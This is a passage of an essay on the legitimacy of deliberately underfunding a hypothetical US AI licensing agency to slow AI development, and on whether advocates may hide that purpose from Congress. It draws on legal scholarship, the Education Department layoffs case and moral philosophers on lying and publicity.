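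Exposure could hurt Public First even if nobody there knew about the plan, because it backs stricter rules with money from a frontier developer. Critics could say that Anthropic had paid for a licensing backlog to hold up its rivals. That accusation would make little sense unless Anthropic already had its licences, since its own applications would be delayed too, but it would match what critics have said about regulatory capture since 2023.

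Exposure would also make it harder for the agency's reviewers to defend legitimate refusals. If they refused a licence because a model helped testers design a biological weapon, the developer could say the refusal was part of the plan to slow AI, instead of having to dispute the test results. The reviewers may not be able to publish the results that would prove otherwise.

If the purpose came out, the agency might get its money. The obvious remedy for deliberate understaffing would be to hire more staff, and Ruth, Castro and the developers might all support that. But the developers would surely ask for more while they had the advantage. They could press Congress to repeal the licence requirement, or to let companies go ahead if the agency hasn't answered within 90 days. If Congress did either, people who wanted slower AI would have a weaker law than an honest campaign might have won.

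### If opponents make the accusation anyway

Dave could reply that none of this gives him a reason to be honest, because campaigners will be accused of a hidden agenda whether or not they have one. Critics were calling licensing a brake on AI in 2023, when there was no agency to underfund, and they will say the same about any bill.

He is right that honesty won't stop the accusations, but a listener learns very little from an accusation that critics would make anyway. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that the bill's supporters secretly want a long queue, and an opponent says that they do. If the opponent would have said so whether or not it was true, the senator has learned nothing, and her estimate should stay at 10%.

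Now suppose she sees an email that is 50 times more likely to exist if the charge is true than if it is false. Her odds that the charge is true go from 1:9 to 50:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 85%. The factor of 50 is invented, but a document is stronger evidence than a charge alone. The crypto industry had been making its accusation for some time before December 2024, and Coinbase still thought it was worth suing to get the letters.

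The election results also count against Dave's argument. Critics had attacked licensing for three years, and voters still swung towards regulation. The critics' unproven charges evidently did little damage, so supporters of licensing still have some credibility to lose.

A better argument for Dave is that even proof of the purpose may not matter much. The FDIC kept its policy for well over a year after its own inspector general described the letters, and Litton's remarks did nothing to save the nuclear industry. Two-thirds of voters expect AI to do more harm than good, so some might not mind a plot to slow it down, or might even welcome one. But if voters are that willing to see AI slowed, a campaigner could openly ask them to support it.

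Supporters of this plan would have to hide its purpose from members of Congress whose votes they need. A licensing law would normally need at least four Republican senators, who would be taking a risk by supporting it under a president who wants faster AI development. If those senators learned that the plan's supporters had wanted the agency to fail, they would have good reason to vote for repeal.

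Ruth would soon need those senators again, because somebody has to persuade Congress every year that the agency will spend its money on reviewing models.

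## Whether starving an agency is a legitimate way to make policy

Suppose every member of Congress had known that the AI licensing agency had half the reviewers it needed, and a majority had voted for its budget anyway. Developers would still wait years for licences the law required them to get. They could object that starving an agency is an illegitimate way to make policy, even if nobody had lied to Congress.

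A decision is legitimate here, roughly, if the way lawmakers reached it gives the losing side reason to accept it even though they still think it's wrong. That takes more than being lawful. Congress could lawfully pass a 900-page bill an hour after printing it, but the losers would have a fair grievance.

### The case for starving an agency

A defender could argue like this:

1. The Constitution lets Congress control federal spending.
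2. Congress doesn't owe any programme enough money to run at full strength.
3. Opponents of regulation have starved agencies for decades, and this is a normal part of politics.
4. A later majority can restore the money.
5. So Congress may leave an AI licensing agency short of money, even in order to slow AI.

Legislatures fought hard for control of spending. Chafetz (2020) told Congress how England's 1689 Bill of Rights condemned James II for raising money in ways that Parliament hadn't granted. In the United States today, according to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), executive branch lawyers and budget officers hold their agencies to what appropriators expected, because an agency that ignores those expectations risks a smaller budget or a restrictive rider the next year.

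Congress's spending power has limits. *Public Functions and Private Resources* (2026) argues that presidents can perform some constitutional functions, such as pardoning criminals and vetoing bills, without any resources from Congress, so Congress can't control those functions by withholding money. Two justices once remarked that Congress couldn't stop pardons by refusing to pay for pens and paper. But reviewing AI models takes trained staff and a lot of computing, and the job would exist only because Congress had created it, so Congress can clearly decide how much to spend on it.

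Most government programmes are not owed full funding. If Congress pays for fewer park rangers than last year, it has set a priority. In *1930s Redux*, the legal scholar Gillian Metzger (2017) defended federal agencies against the first Trump administration, which had proposed deep budget cuts to many of them. According to a critic writing in Law & Liberty (*We the Bureaucrats*), she argues that once Congress delegates work to agencies, the Constitution requires it to set up certain familiar parts of the administrative state. The critic couldn't remember anyone else making that claim. Even if Metzger is right, that requirement is much weaker than a duty to hire 30 reviewers instead of 15.

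A bigger weakness in the premise is that licences are compulsory. If Congress stops funding a museum and it closes, people can go elsewhere, but if Congress stops funding licensing while keeping the requirement, companies can't release their models or get permission from anyone else. A person could agree that Congress has no duty to fund museums and still think that it owes licence applicants an answer.

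Plenty of evidence shows that politicians cripple agencies. The political scientist Terry Moe explained why in a 1989 essay, "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure". According to the student notes archived as Wikisum's *Moe*, he argued that groups who lose the fight over creating an agency still help to design it, and ask for procedures that let them appeal, delay and interfere. The winners expect their opponents to run the agency one day, so they also make it worse by tying it down with rigid rules. Moe's examples include the federal workplace safety agency, which got inflexible duties from the unions and a fragmented structure from business.

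Later presidents and officials have withheld money and staff for the same purpose. *Structural Deregulation* (Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs, 2021) mentions Richard Nixon, who refused to spend money Congress had provided, and Ronald Reagan, whose administration deliberately left agencies understaffed.

But Moe explained this behaviour without defending it, and he thought the country's political institutions needed reform. The long history of starving agencies does make some complaints hypocritical. A legislator who supported Reagan's cuts to regulatory agencies, for example, can hardly call it illegitimate to underfund an AI licensing agency. But that history doesn't rebut the same complaint from a start-up founder or a voter who never approved of the tactic.

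The last premise, that a later majority can restore the money, is partly right. Congress has to pass spending laws every year, so opponents of the shortage would get regular chances to end it, which is more than they would get under a permanent ban. But restoring the money takes more votes than blocking it, and the agency would still have to work through the backlog of applications.

The defender has shown that Congress has the power to underfund the agency deliberately and that this tactic has been tried before. The argument is much weaker on what Congress owes the people it has forbidden to act without a license.

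### A permission that nobody can use

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight ways of failing to make law. Two of them are making rules that demand the impossible and announcing one set of rules while officials act on a different one.

If the agency that issues AI licences has no funding, developers can still obey the law by releasing nothing, so the law doesn't quite demand the impossible of them. But they can't meet its condition for release, because no safety test they could run would get them a licence. The law may also demand the impossible of officials, if it orders the agency to decide every application within 180 days and Congress funds no staff to review them.

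Fuller's point that officials must follow the published rules fits better. Under the statute, a company may release a model that passes the tests, but in practice officials let nobody release anything. A developer might spend $20 million on the required tests because the law promises a decision, and then find that nobody will look at the results. Under an outright ban, it would not have spent the money. Fuller thought that citizens' duty to follow the published rules comes with a duty on the government to judge them by those rules.

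An agency with little funding still grants some licences, so the gap between the rule and the practice is smaller than if it granted none, though the gap widens as the backlog of applications grows.

OpenAI's lawyers would foresee the slowdown from the agency's budget, but most voters would see only a law that promised careful reviews. If new models stopped appearing, voters might not know why.

Suppose the manager of a small hospital has been waiting a year for a model she wants to use. The head of the licensing agency blames the budget. Her congressman says he voted for both the licensing law and the agency's funding. The appropriator blames an overall limit on spending, and the White House says it asked for more. They may all be telling the truth, but she still doesn't know whom to vote against, and a voter who is pleased about the delay doesn't know whom to thank. If Congress had voted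 on a one-year ban, both could look up how their representatives voted.

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public administration, made a similar complaint in *Administrative Burden: Policymaking by Other Means* (2018). They argue that the burdens of getting something from the government, including finding out about it, filling in the forms and coping with the stress, are often political choices. Extra paperwork looks like a technical matter, but it can keep people away from a benefit or a right without any legislator voting to abolish it.

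Herd and Moynihan also argue that burdens fall hardest on people with the fewest resources to deal with them. They mostly write about individuals trying to vote or get health insurance. Large developers such as OpenAI aren't vulnerable in the same way, but smaller ones are. A start-up with enough cash for six months can go bankrupt during a nine-month wait that barely affects Google. And if companies could speed up a licence by calling the right official, as in the export-licence backlog, the delay would depend on a company's influence in Washington instead of on how dangerous its model is.

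This objection is much weaker if the licensing law covers only companies that spend billions of dollars on AI. Those companies might still have unequal influence, but none of them would be helpless.

### When a president empties an agency

A forceful recent argument against starving agencies comes from a dispute over firing staff at the Education Department. In March 2025 Education Secretary Linda McMahon announced she was cutting the department from 4,133 employees to 2,183, and President Trump ordered her to start closing it. Twenty states, the District of Columbia, school districts and unions sued, and a federal judge ordered the department to reinstate the staff.

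In *McMahon v. New York* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court lifted that order while the case continued. The majority gave no reasons and, as Walsh (2025) noted, did not finally rule on whether the layoffs were lawful.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by two colleagues. She reasoned that only Congress can abolish the department, and that the president must carry out the duties Congress has given it. If he fires everyone needed to do the work, the duties stay in the statute but have no effect. In her view, the majority had given him "the power to repeal statutes by firing all those necessary to carry them out". She accepted that a president may lawfully trim an agency, but McMahon had called these cuts "the first step on the road to a total shutdown" and admitted that the department hadn't analysed their effect on its work.

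One of Sotomayor's examples resembles an AI licensing queue, because the applicant needed an official's approval to proceed and there were too few officials. Colleges need the department's certification before they can enrol students who rely on federal aid. A technical college in Washington State waited 18.5 weeks to renew the certification of one campus, a process that used to take less than seven. The college missed the start of term, and enrolment was less than a fifth of what it had expected.

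In the lower courts the government said the president was streamlining the department and cutting "bureaucratic bloat". It didn't claim that a president alone could abolish it. Before the Supreme Court it mostly argued about procedure, saying that the states' injuries were too speculative, that disputes over federal jobs belong before special boards, and that the judge couldn't order the department to take people back. In its application, quoted by Law&Crime, the government denied that the judge had any jurisdiction "to second-guess the Executive's internal management decisions".

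After the ruling, McMahon said that the president has "the ultimate authority to make decisions about staffing levels", according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Trump Continue Education Department Layoffs*. Her argument has some merit, because somebody has to decide how many people a job needs, and judges have no particular expertise in that. It would work against a complaint about a 5% cut, but it is a weak response to Sotomayor's complaint that the president had no intention of getting the job done.

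The legal scholars Freeman and Jacobs distinguish ordinary deregulation, where an agency repeals a rule in public and opponents can sue, from "structural deregulation", where a president wears down the agency itself by leaving posts empty, moving its resources or pushing out its experts. They call structural deregulation "stealthier" and consider it harder to reverse.

David Noll, in *Administrative Sabotage*, uses the narrower term "sabotage" for an agency's deliberate attempt to kill or nullify a programme that Congress told it to run. A tax service that refuses to carry out 10,000 audits that Congress has ordered and paid for is slacking, but if it also fires everyone who knows how to do them, it commits sabotage, because the next director can't simply start them again. A new law has to get past many opponents and win support from a wide range of legislators, but a president who kills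 the programme afterwards does so without doing either.

Some officials reply that presidents win elections too. Noll answers that Congress as a whole represents practically the same voters as the president, and that a candidate could in theory win the presidency with support from about a quarter of the electorate. Kovacs (2021) thinks Noll, Freeman and Jacobs all understate a wider problem with the presidency.

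By Noll's definition, an agency head who left reviewers' posts empty so that nobody could get an AI licence would be a saboteur. She would nullify the part of the statute that requires her to decide applications, while leaving the ban on unlicensed models in force.

### When Congress does it

None of this applies as easily to appropriators. Noll treats sabotage as an agency disobeying Congress, but if Congress passes a licensing law one year and decides not to fund it the next, it has only changed its own mind. In *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (2025), Freeman and Jacobs say they don't object to shrinking agencies as such, and that presidents who want a smaller government can get one lawfully by working with Congress.

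But the members who withhold the money may be a much smaller group than the coalition that passed the law. Suppose a licensing law gets 60 votes in the Senate, 25 from senators who want AI to slow down as much as possible and 35 from senators who want careful reviews followed by a release. The remaining 40 want no licence at all. A bill to ban new frontier models would lose 25 to 75. But if an appropriator from the group of 25 can block funding for the reviewers, the licensing law will still work as a ban.

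This seems to be the best argument against starving an agency that Congress itself created. Congress has done more than go back on part of a bargain. The 35 senators agreed to a restriction because it came with a way to satisfy it, and now the restriction remains without one.

A defender can point out that the other 75 senators could vote for the money. They would first have to notice the shortage and care enough to take the money from something else, and they would need the agreement of the House and usually the president. Both chambers also passed the spending law, so Congress has in some sense consented to the shortage. How much that consent matters depends on whether members knew about the shortage when they voted.

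### A spending bar and a quiet shortfall

An appropriations rider could forbid the agency to spend anything on granting frontier licences before 1 October 2029, and its sponsor could explain on the Senate floor that she wants to stop new models until then. The rider would fail by 25 to 75 if senators voted as they did on the ban. If it passed, a majority would have supported the delay, and developers would have much less to complain about.

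Most of the objections are weaker in this version. Voters can find out who supported the bar. Anyone who checks both the licensing law and the spending law will know that officials can't read applications, so nobody has to spend $20 million on one. There is no queue for Google to jump, and although it could still lobby for a waiver, so could its rivals. Fuller might well have wondered why Congress didn't just pass a ban, but the rules and the practice would match.

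The rider is open to criticism because members often vote on a spending bill as a whole, so they might accept a clause they dislike to keep the government open. If the 25 senators threatened a shutdown over it, they could win without persuading anyone. That is a real fault, but it would be visible, and Congress makes many other decisions this way. The sponsor would also normally have to win the argument again each year.

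In a quiet shortfall, the agency might need 30 reviewers while the bill pays for 15 and the committee report mentions fiscal restraint. No member has to vote on whether to slow AI. The 35 senators who wanted reviews may not realise that the number of reviewers matters, and some of them will have left office by the time developers face a three-year wait. The objections about responsibility, influence and broken promises all apply to this case.

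Quietly underfunding an agency on purpose is hard to condemn because it looks the same from outside as a genuine shortage of money. If Congress really can't spare the money, developers still wait three years and the start-up still goes bankrupt. If those effects were enough to make an agency illegitimate, then every agency with a long queue would be illegitimate, and so would a good part of any government.

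A more sensible standard is that when Congress requires a licence, it should either fund the agency well enough to decide applications within a reasonable time or say plainly that it won't. An honest Congress may fall short for a year or two, but it can fix the problem once the queue becomes obvious, whereas an appropriator who wants the queue has no reason to. Nobody has to know her motives to apply the standard. If the agency reports every year that it needs 15 more reviewers, and Congress refuses every year without changing the licence requirement, Congress is responsible for the resulting delays.

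### The same standard for other agencies

People who called the Education Department layoffs illegitimate and people who were not bothered by them should both be able to say what they think of an AI licensing agency that is missing half its staff.

Good policy results aren't enough to make starving an agency legitimate, because people disagree about which policies are good. A campaigner may say that starving an environmental agency hurts the public, while starving an AI agency protects it. She may be right, and that would be a good reason to prefer one outcome. But a legislator who thinks that environmental rules destroy jobs can make the same argument in reverse, and judging legitimacy by results would not settle their disagreement.

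A better reason to treat cases differently is who withholds the money. Noll recounts that Mick Mulvaney, who had once sponsored a bill to abolish the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took it over in 2017 and declined to request money for its operations. He was supposed to be carrying out the law. Someone can consistently condemn him and still accept Congress withholding money from an AI agency, but she must then also accept Congress openly cutting the budget of an environmental agency she likes.

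She should also decide whether Congress may protect an agency from later cuts. The consumer bureau doesn't depend on annual appropriations, and AIER's *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution* traces current fights over shrinking the bureau to that arrangement. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. Noll recommends designing programmes to be harder to sabotage. A sponsor who fought for secure funding at the consumer bureau but left it out of an AI licensing bill would need to explain why.

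A conservative who likes small agencies could argue that starving an AI licensing agency is different, because companies have to stop when it loses its reviewers, whereas they can keep operating when an environmental agency loses its inspectors. On this view, a government may do less for people, but may not forbid them to act without a permit and then refuse to process the permit. This distinction is principled and close to Fuller's objection, but it depends on the default rule, not the subject. He should therefore also object when a factory can't open because the environmental permit office has no staff, and he should object on behalf of the college in Washington State.

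An environmentalist might reply that he has left out the people whom the inspectors protected. She has a point, since Noll counts the loss to a programme's intended beneficiaries among the harms of sabotage. But the public was also supposed to benefit from the AI agency's reviews, and would lose them if the agency were starved. If the licence covers only release, companies would still be running the dangerous models internally, so she can't assume that starving the agency protects anyone.

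Someone who fears that AI could kill everyone might ask for an exception, and Noll allows for one. If Abraham Lincoln had used the executive branch to undermine the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, under which officials returned escaped slaves to their owners, nobody today would blame him. In Noll's view, Lincoln's sabotage would still have conflicted with the constitutional scheme, but the evil of slavery would have justified it.

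An AI licensing law is a poor match for that case. The Fugitive Slave Act was itself unjust, and undermining it would have helped the people it harmed. Someone who starves an AI agency weakens reviews that might make people safer, in order to get a delay that Congress didn't approve. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is. An official who sincerely believed that slow drug approvals were killing patients could claim the same exception to let drugs through unchecked.

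The danger from frontier AI could still be great enough to outweigh these objections. But anyone who argues this is no longer defending underfunding as legitimate, and should first be able to show why openly trying to slow AI wouldn't be enough. Sanders and Casar have already put a proposal for an open pause before Congress.

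## Whether advocates may hide the purpose

An advocate who thinks AI is dangerous enough to excuse deliberately underfunding an agency still has to decide what to tell the senators whose votes she needs. She could lie to them, mislead them with true statements, or leave something out. Most people think lying is the worst of these, though all three can leave a senator with the same false belief.

### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

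Suppose a lobbyist expects licences to take three years, and a senator asks him how long they will take. If he says "about six months", he is lying, on the usual definition, because he is saying something he believes is false to get her to believe it. If he says the bill requires a decision within 180 days, he is telling the truth but misleading her, because he wants her to think companies will get decisions that quickly. If she doesn't ask and he doesn't bring it up, he is withholding what he expects.

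Withholding information is often innocent. A senator doesn't expect a lobbyist to list every weakness in the bill he supports, and no meeting is long enough for that. Withholding becomes deceptive when the lobbyist keeps quiet so that the senator goes on believing something false, especially if she got the belief from him.

Some people would call all of this lying. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, told people who worry about AI that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false. One reader objected that this is at most a lie by omission, and that most people don't think omission is as bad. Alfour answered such objections in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars* (2023). He calls anything a lie if it predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks, so a person can lie by accident.

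The disagreement is partly about the word "dishonesty". Huppert and Levine, researchers whose work Chicago Booth describes, use it for communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs, which also includes misleading people and dodging their questions. But Alfour's definition leaves out intention, so it puts a lobbyist who forgets to mention a budget cut in much the same category as one who hopes nobody notices it, though the two are doing different things. "Deception" is a better general word for lying, misleading, and any silence meant to keep a false belief in place.

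People who prefer misleading to lying usually say that the listener drew her own conclusion and could have asked for more information. That defence no longer works once the senator asks, "Will they have enough staff to meet the 180-day deadline?" The lobbyist then has to lie, dodge the question or tell her the truth.

### Three advocates

Suppose Helen asks Congress to fund 15 reviewers for an agency that needs 30, and tells every senator she meets that she wants to delay new models. The senators can object that underfunding an agency is a bad way to slow AI, but they can't complain that she deceived them. She has to be equally open with everyone, though. Explaining her aim in a newsletter for supporters wouldn't excuse her for mentioning only the deficit to senators.

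Dave, a lobbyist who wants license applications to pile up, promises senators prompt safety reviews and then lobbies to cut the budget for them. If he says the agency will decide applications within six months, he is lying. If he says only that companies deserve a prompt answer, he may even believe it. The careful wording makes little difference, because it still leads senators to expect prompt reviews while he works to prevent them. He is hiding a problem he is trying to cause, whereas an ordinary evasive lobbyist hides one he can't fix.

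Suppose Martin, an advocate, sincerely supports licensing but says nothing when the spending bill halves the agency's budget. Whether he has done anything wrong depends mostly on what he said earlier. If he told a senator in March that reviews would take six months, he believed it then, but after the cut he knows she is relying on something he told her that is no longer true, and he ought to phone her. If he only ever argued that someone should test dangerous models, his silence might be timid, but it is hard to call it deceit, because the senator has the same budget figures as he does and her own staff to read them.

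His reason for keeping quiet matters too. He may get one meeting a month with her office and want to use it for something else. Or he may have started to like the idea of a queue, in which case he has moved much closer to Dave's position, perhaps without noticing, even though he has said nothing false.

An advocate can also back licensing because she thinks a pause is unachievable. The reader who objected to Leahy and Alfour compared this to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 and campaigns for $15. The reader argued that this isn't dishonest unless the campaigner conceals the preference for $20 elsewhere. This seems right, but it doesn't help Dave, because he asks for reviews that he hopes won't happen, while the wage campaigner does want employers to pay the $15.

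### The argument for concealment

Dave could defend himself like this:

1. Slower AI development would avert very great harm.
2. Open advocacy cannot achieve it.
3. The covert route probably can.
4. Deception is permissible when the first three premises hold.

### Whether slower AI averts great harm

People who worry about AI tend to argue mainly for one of the first premise's two claims, that advanced AI could be catastrophic. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) cited a survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times.

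The other claim is that slowing AI would reduce the danger, which doesn't follow automatically. Grace collected objections to it. One is that safety research may be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, so a delay years earlier would gain little. Another is that advanced AI might protect people from other catastrophes, and a delay would postpone that protection. She thought many of the objections were at least somewhat wrong. Her first guess was that people should "probably" try to slow some AI research, but she said she had no strong view.

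The argument for hiding the purpose is attractive even if delay reduces the risk only slightly, because the stakes are so large. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 10%, and a delay lowers it to 9.5%. With about eight billion people alive, the delay saves 40 million lives in expectation, which makes misleading 35 senators look trivial.

But the same calculation can also weigh against deception. If the deception causes a backlash that leaves Congress unwilling to regulate AI, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 10.5%, the expected loss is 40 million lives. High stakes make it more important to know whether deception would raise or lower the risk, but Dave can't establish which by pointing to the stakes.

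Grace explored a related question with a simple model of two developers racing to build human-level AI. Each divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. She found a case where one developer should put everything into safety, and certainly lose the race, even though its rival put everything into speed. The careful developer's work made the rival half safe, which was worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. She warned that the models probably weren't very good.

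Her result depends on the slower side doing safety work that the other side can use. Understaffing an agency doesn't make a company do that work. A company waiting for a licence can spend the time on safety research or on training its next model.

### Whether open advocacy has failed

When Grace wrote her essay in 2022, there was little evidence on whether open advocacy for slower AI worked, because so few people had tried it. In her experience, people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed actively slowing it down. She suspected that they associated "slow down AI" with sabotage and terrorism rather than duller activities such as lobbying companies to agree on when to pause. She wanted people to pursue slowing AI "straightforwardly".

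By the autumn of 2026 many more people were trying, among them Sanders, Casar and the AI company employees who endorsed their bill. The week before the bill was introduced, Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. The governors of Maryland and California, both possible presidential candidates in 2028, each announced measures on AI within about a week. The Los Angeles Times noted that Trump's resistance to oversight had put him at odds with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run three of the companies he would oversee.

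Some of this is support for oversight rather than for a slowdown. A chief executive who asks Congress for guardrails may not want to wait nine months for a licence. Still, it is hard to argue that no respectable person can raise the subject.

Polls also suggest, though not strongly, that an advocate who openly proposed a slowdown wouldn't start with a hostile public. In a survey by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Most voters in the NBC exit poll expected more harm than good from AI. But neither question was about accepting slower development, and a voter who worries about a data centre's water use might be content for the company to build it in another county.

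Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, offers a different explanation for the lack of progress. He says most policymakers and members of the public have never heard of extinction risk from AI or of what it would take to prevent superintelligence. He thinks policy organisations worry too much about persuading people and seeming respectable, when they should start by informing them. He created a campaign on this model for the advocacy group ControlAI, so he isn't a neutral judge. If he is right, most of these people haven't rejected a slowdown, since they have never been asked to consider one.

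The second premise is stronger in the short term, because an openly proposed pause probably won't get past Trump before 2029. But a licensing law faces the same president and Senate. Dave can't argue that honesty is hopeless because of Trump and then assume that Trump will sign a bill with the licence requirement Dave needs.

Dave also doesn't have to show that the open route "cannot" succeed. Someone who judges only by results would compare the two routes. Suppose either would delay American models by nine months, foreign rivals are four months behind and work independently, and China has a one-in-five chance of matching an open pause. An open pause, if it passes, would then delay the world's best public model by five months on average (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4). A covert delay would hold it back by four, because nobody can offer China a secret delay in exchange for a matching pause. On delay alone,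 the covert route would therefore do better only if it were more than 1.25 times as likely to succeed.

That standard isn't very demanding, and Dave might meet it if an open pause is close to hopeless. It becomes more demanding if the comparison includes the safety reviews he would give up. The third premise, that the covert route probably works, is also doubtful because developers could end the shortage by offering to pay for the reviewers.

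### Plans that fail when people hear about them

The fourth premise would still need a defence even if the other three were true. Many philosophers think a public policy is suspect if it works only while people don't know about it.

Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) contains the classic statement of the objection to hiding a plan's purpose. Kant wrote that actions that affect other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A maxim is the principle that a person acts on. Kant thought that if someone has to keep a plan secret because everybody would resist it, the plan probably treats people unjustly.

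Dave's maxim would be something like "promise reviews to get a licensing law, then keep the reviewers away". If he announced it, the senators who wanted reviews would vote no. Helen announces her maxim every day, so it passes Kant's publicity test. Passing doesn't make it a good policy, and Kant pointed out that a sufficiently powerful ruler can openly announce unjust plans.

The test would forbid too much if it were applied to every act. A tax inspector can't give notice of a surprise inspection, and police can't tell a gang which of its members is an undercover officer. In his 1996 essay "The Publicity Principle", the legal philosopher David Luban suggested applying the test to the policy of keeping the secret instead. The police can tell everyone that they use undercover officers, and debate when they should, without naming any of them.

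Dave can try the same move with a general policy that advocates may mislead Congress about a safety bill if they think the danger is great enough. Once senators heard of this policy, they would stop believing anything safety advocates told them, including Ruth's honest requests for more staff. So his plan fails on Luban's version too.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls argued that a just society's basic principles must be public, meaning that everyone can know and accept them, and know that others accept them. His later work on "public reason" is more directly relevant to lobbying. He thought that on fundamental political questions, citizens and officials owe each other reasons that they sincerely consider sufficient and that others could reasonably accept.

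A senator who wants models tested and also likes the delay can meet this standard by arguing for tests, because testing alone would be enough to win her vote. Dave can't, because testing is a reason other people could accept but not his own, and he is trying to prevent testing. Rawls mainly had constitutional essentials and basic justice in mind, and an agency's staffing may fall outside those. But the wish to avoid being voted down by people who understand the proposal seems to matter whether or not it does.

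### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

At least one great philosopher, Henry Sidgwick, supports Dave's position. Sidgwick was a Victorian utilitarian who thought that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he accepted the awkward result that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly, because an act may do good if one person does it quietly but harm if it becomes a general practice. He added that it might be best to keep this opinion fairly secret too. Philosophers call this view esoteric morality.

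Bernard Williams used the phrase "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, to criticise the idea of a small group that understands the real reasons for the rules and manages a population that doesn't. Dave's plan looks a lot like this. He and a few colleagues know why the licences are late, while everyone else, from hospital managers to the members of Congress who are supposed to be governing, hears only that budgets are tight.

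De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick against Williams. They argue that consequentialism implies that secrecy is sometimes right, and that people can accept the theory while feeling disapproval of some of its results. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that the standard arguments for requiring a moral theory to be public fail. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in Morality*, replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer that moral rules should be suitable for wide public acceptance, and that people have to be able to teach them to children and use them to justify their behaviour to each other.

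The dispute is still open, and Dave may reasonably side with Sidgwick. Sidgwick would in principle permit him to hide his purpose, but only if the secret holds, and Dave's plan needs several people to stay quiet for years. Sidgwick's exceptions also have to be rare, and Dave can't be the only person in Washington who believes he understands a matter of life and death better than Congress does. A lobbyist for faster AI could use the same permission to hide a model's dangerous test results. If both of them used it, senators could not rely on what either told them.

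Another difficulty is that people are debating on public forums whether safety advocates should hide things, so anyone can look up a morality that is supposed to be esoteric.

### Bok's test and Walzer's emergency

Other writers accept that lying is sometimes justified and try to say when. Sissela Bok, in *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978), starts from a presumption against lying, which, unlike telling the truth, needs a reason. She says a person tempted to lie should first look for an honest way to the same end. If there isn't one, the person should weigh the moral reasons on both sides and ask what a public of reasonable people would say about the lie. That public has to include people who might be lied to, because liars tend to overrate their own good intentions and overlook the harm to trust.

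Dave has trouble with the first step because Helen is already campaigning honestly for the same delay. He can reply that she will lose, but he then has to imagine explaining the lie to a reasonable group that includes the senators who voted for reviews. Some of them might forgive a lie that prevented an extinction, but they would presumably want to know why he hadn't trusted them with the evidence that persuaded him. His only good answer seems to be that he had tried and they weren't convinced.

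Michael Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency" is a more permissive standard in some ways. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that Britain could justify bombing German cities early in the Second World War, although this meant deliberately killing civilians. His reasons were that a Nazi victory would have been an exceptional evil, that it seemed close, and that Britain had few other means of striking back. He thought the bombing became wrong once the danger had receded and other means were available. He also thought that leaders who break such a basic rule remain guilty of breaking it.

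Human extinction is easily bad enough to qualify, but the threat must also be imminent, and a small budget takes years to produce a long queue of licence applications. If catastrophe is a year away, the queue will form too late to prevent it. If it is ten years away, advocates have time to make their case openly. Giving the agency no money would stop licences at once, but that would be much harder to present as thrift.

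Dave could rightly object that misleading senators is far less serious than bombing civilians, so excusing it shouldn't require a supreme emergency. Even Alfour, who is about as strict on lying as anyone in this debate, accepts lying to a murderer at the door to protect a friend, though a threat to one person is not a supreme emergency.

The murderer has no claim to the truth, however, because he would use it to kill someone. A senator asks what a bill will do because her job is to decide whether it should become law. If she votes against it after hearing about the three-year wait, she may be making a terrible mistake, but voters elected her to make that decision. A lesser wrong needs less justification, but Dave would still have to show that the lie was necessary and likely to work.

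### The argument among people worried about AI

People who fear advanced AI have argued for years about candour, but usually about whether to admit how frightened they are rather than about agencies' budgets.

Leahy and Alfour described reasoning they kept hearing in private. Someone believes that work on human-level AI should stop, decides that this is infeasible, and supports something milder while hiding the original belief to seem reasonable. Leahy and Alfour argued that this makes it harder for everybody else to be honest. When they called for a stop, people told them that few safety experts shared their view, and they blamed experts who agreed with them privately but didn't say so. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to match more powerful models with stronger safety measures. They said that experts who privately wanted a halt praised these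 policies much more loudly than they called for one.

They also asked whether a person should be honest even if honesty seems to increase the chance of doom. They answered yes, partly because they thought lying has more bad side effects than people expect. In 2023 they had mostly their own experience to support that prediction. But the point about allies applies well to Helen and Dave, because every time Dave assures a senator that serious safety advocates only want quick reviews, he makes Helen look like a crank.

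The most careful defence of keeping quiet came in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (Habryka and OliviaJ, 2023), a dialogue written in response. OliviaJ had once been as critical of reticence as Leahy and Alfour, but became more sympathetic to it after moving to Washington. She had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after the person mentioned extinction. The ideas also take a long time to explain, so she was often tempted to mention them briefly and then talk about something true that needed less explanation, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons.

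She thought a drawback was that listeners would get the wrong idea of what worried her most, even if every statement was true. A calm speech about balancing innovation and safety doesn't sound like it comes from someone who thinks everyone might die. She tentatively thought people could leave things out but should answer direct questions honestly.

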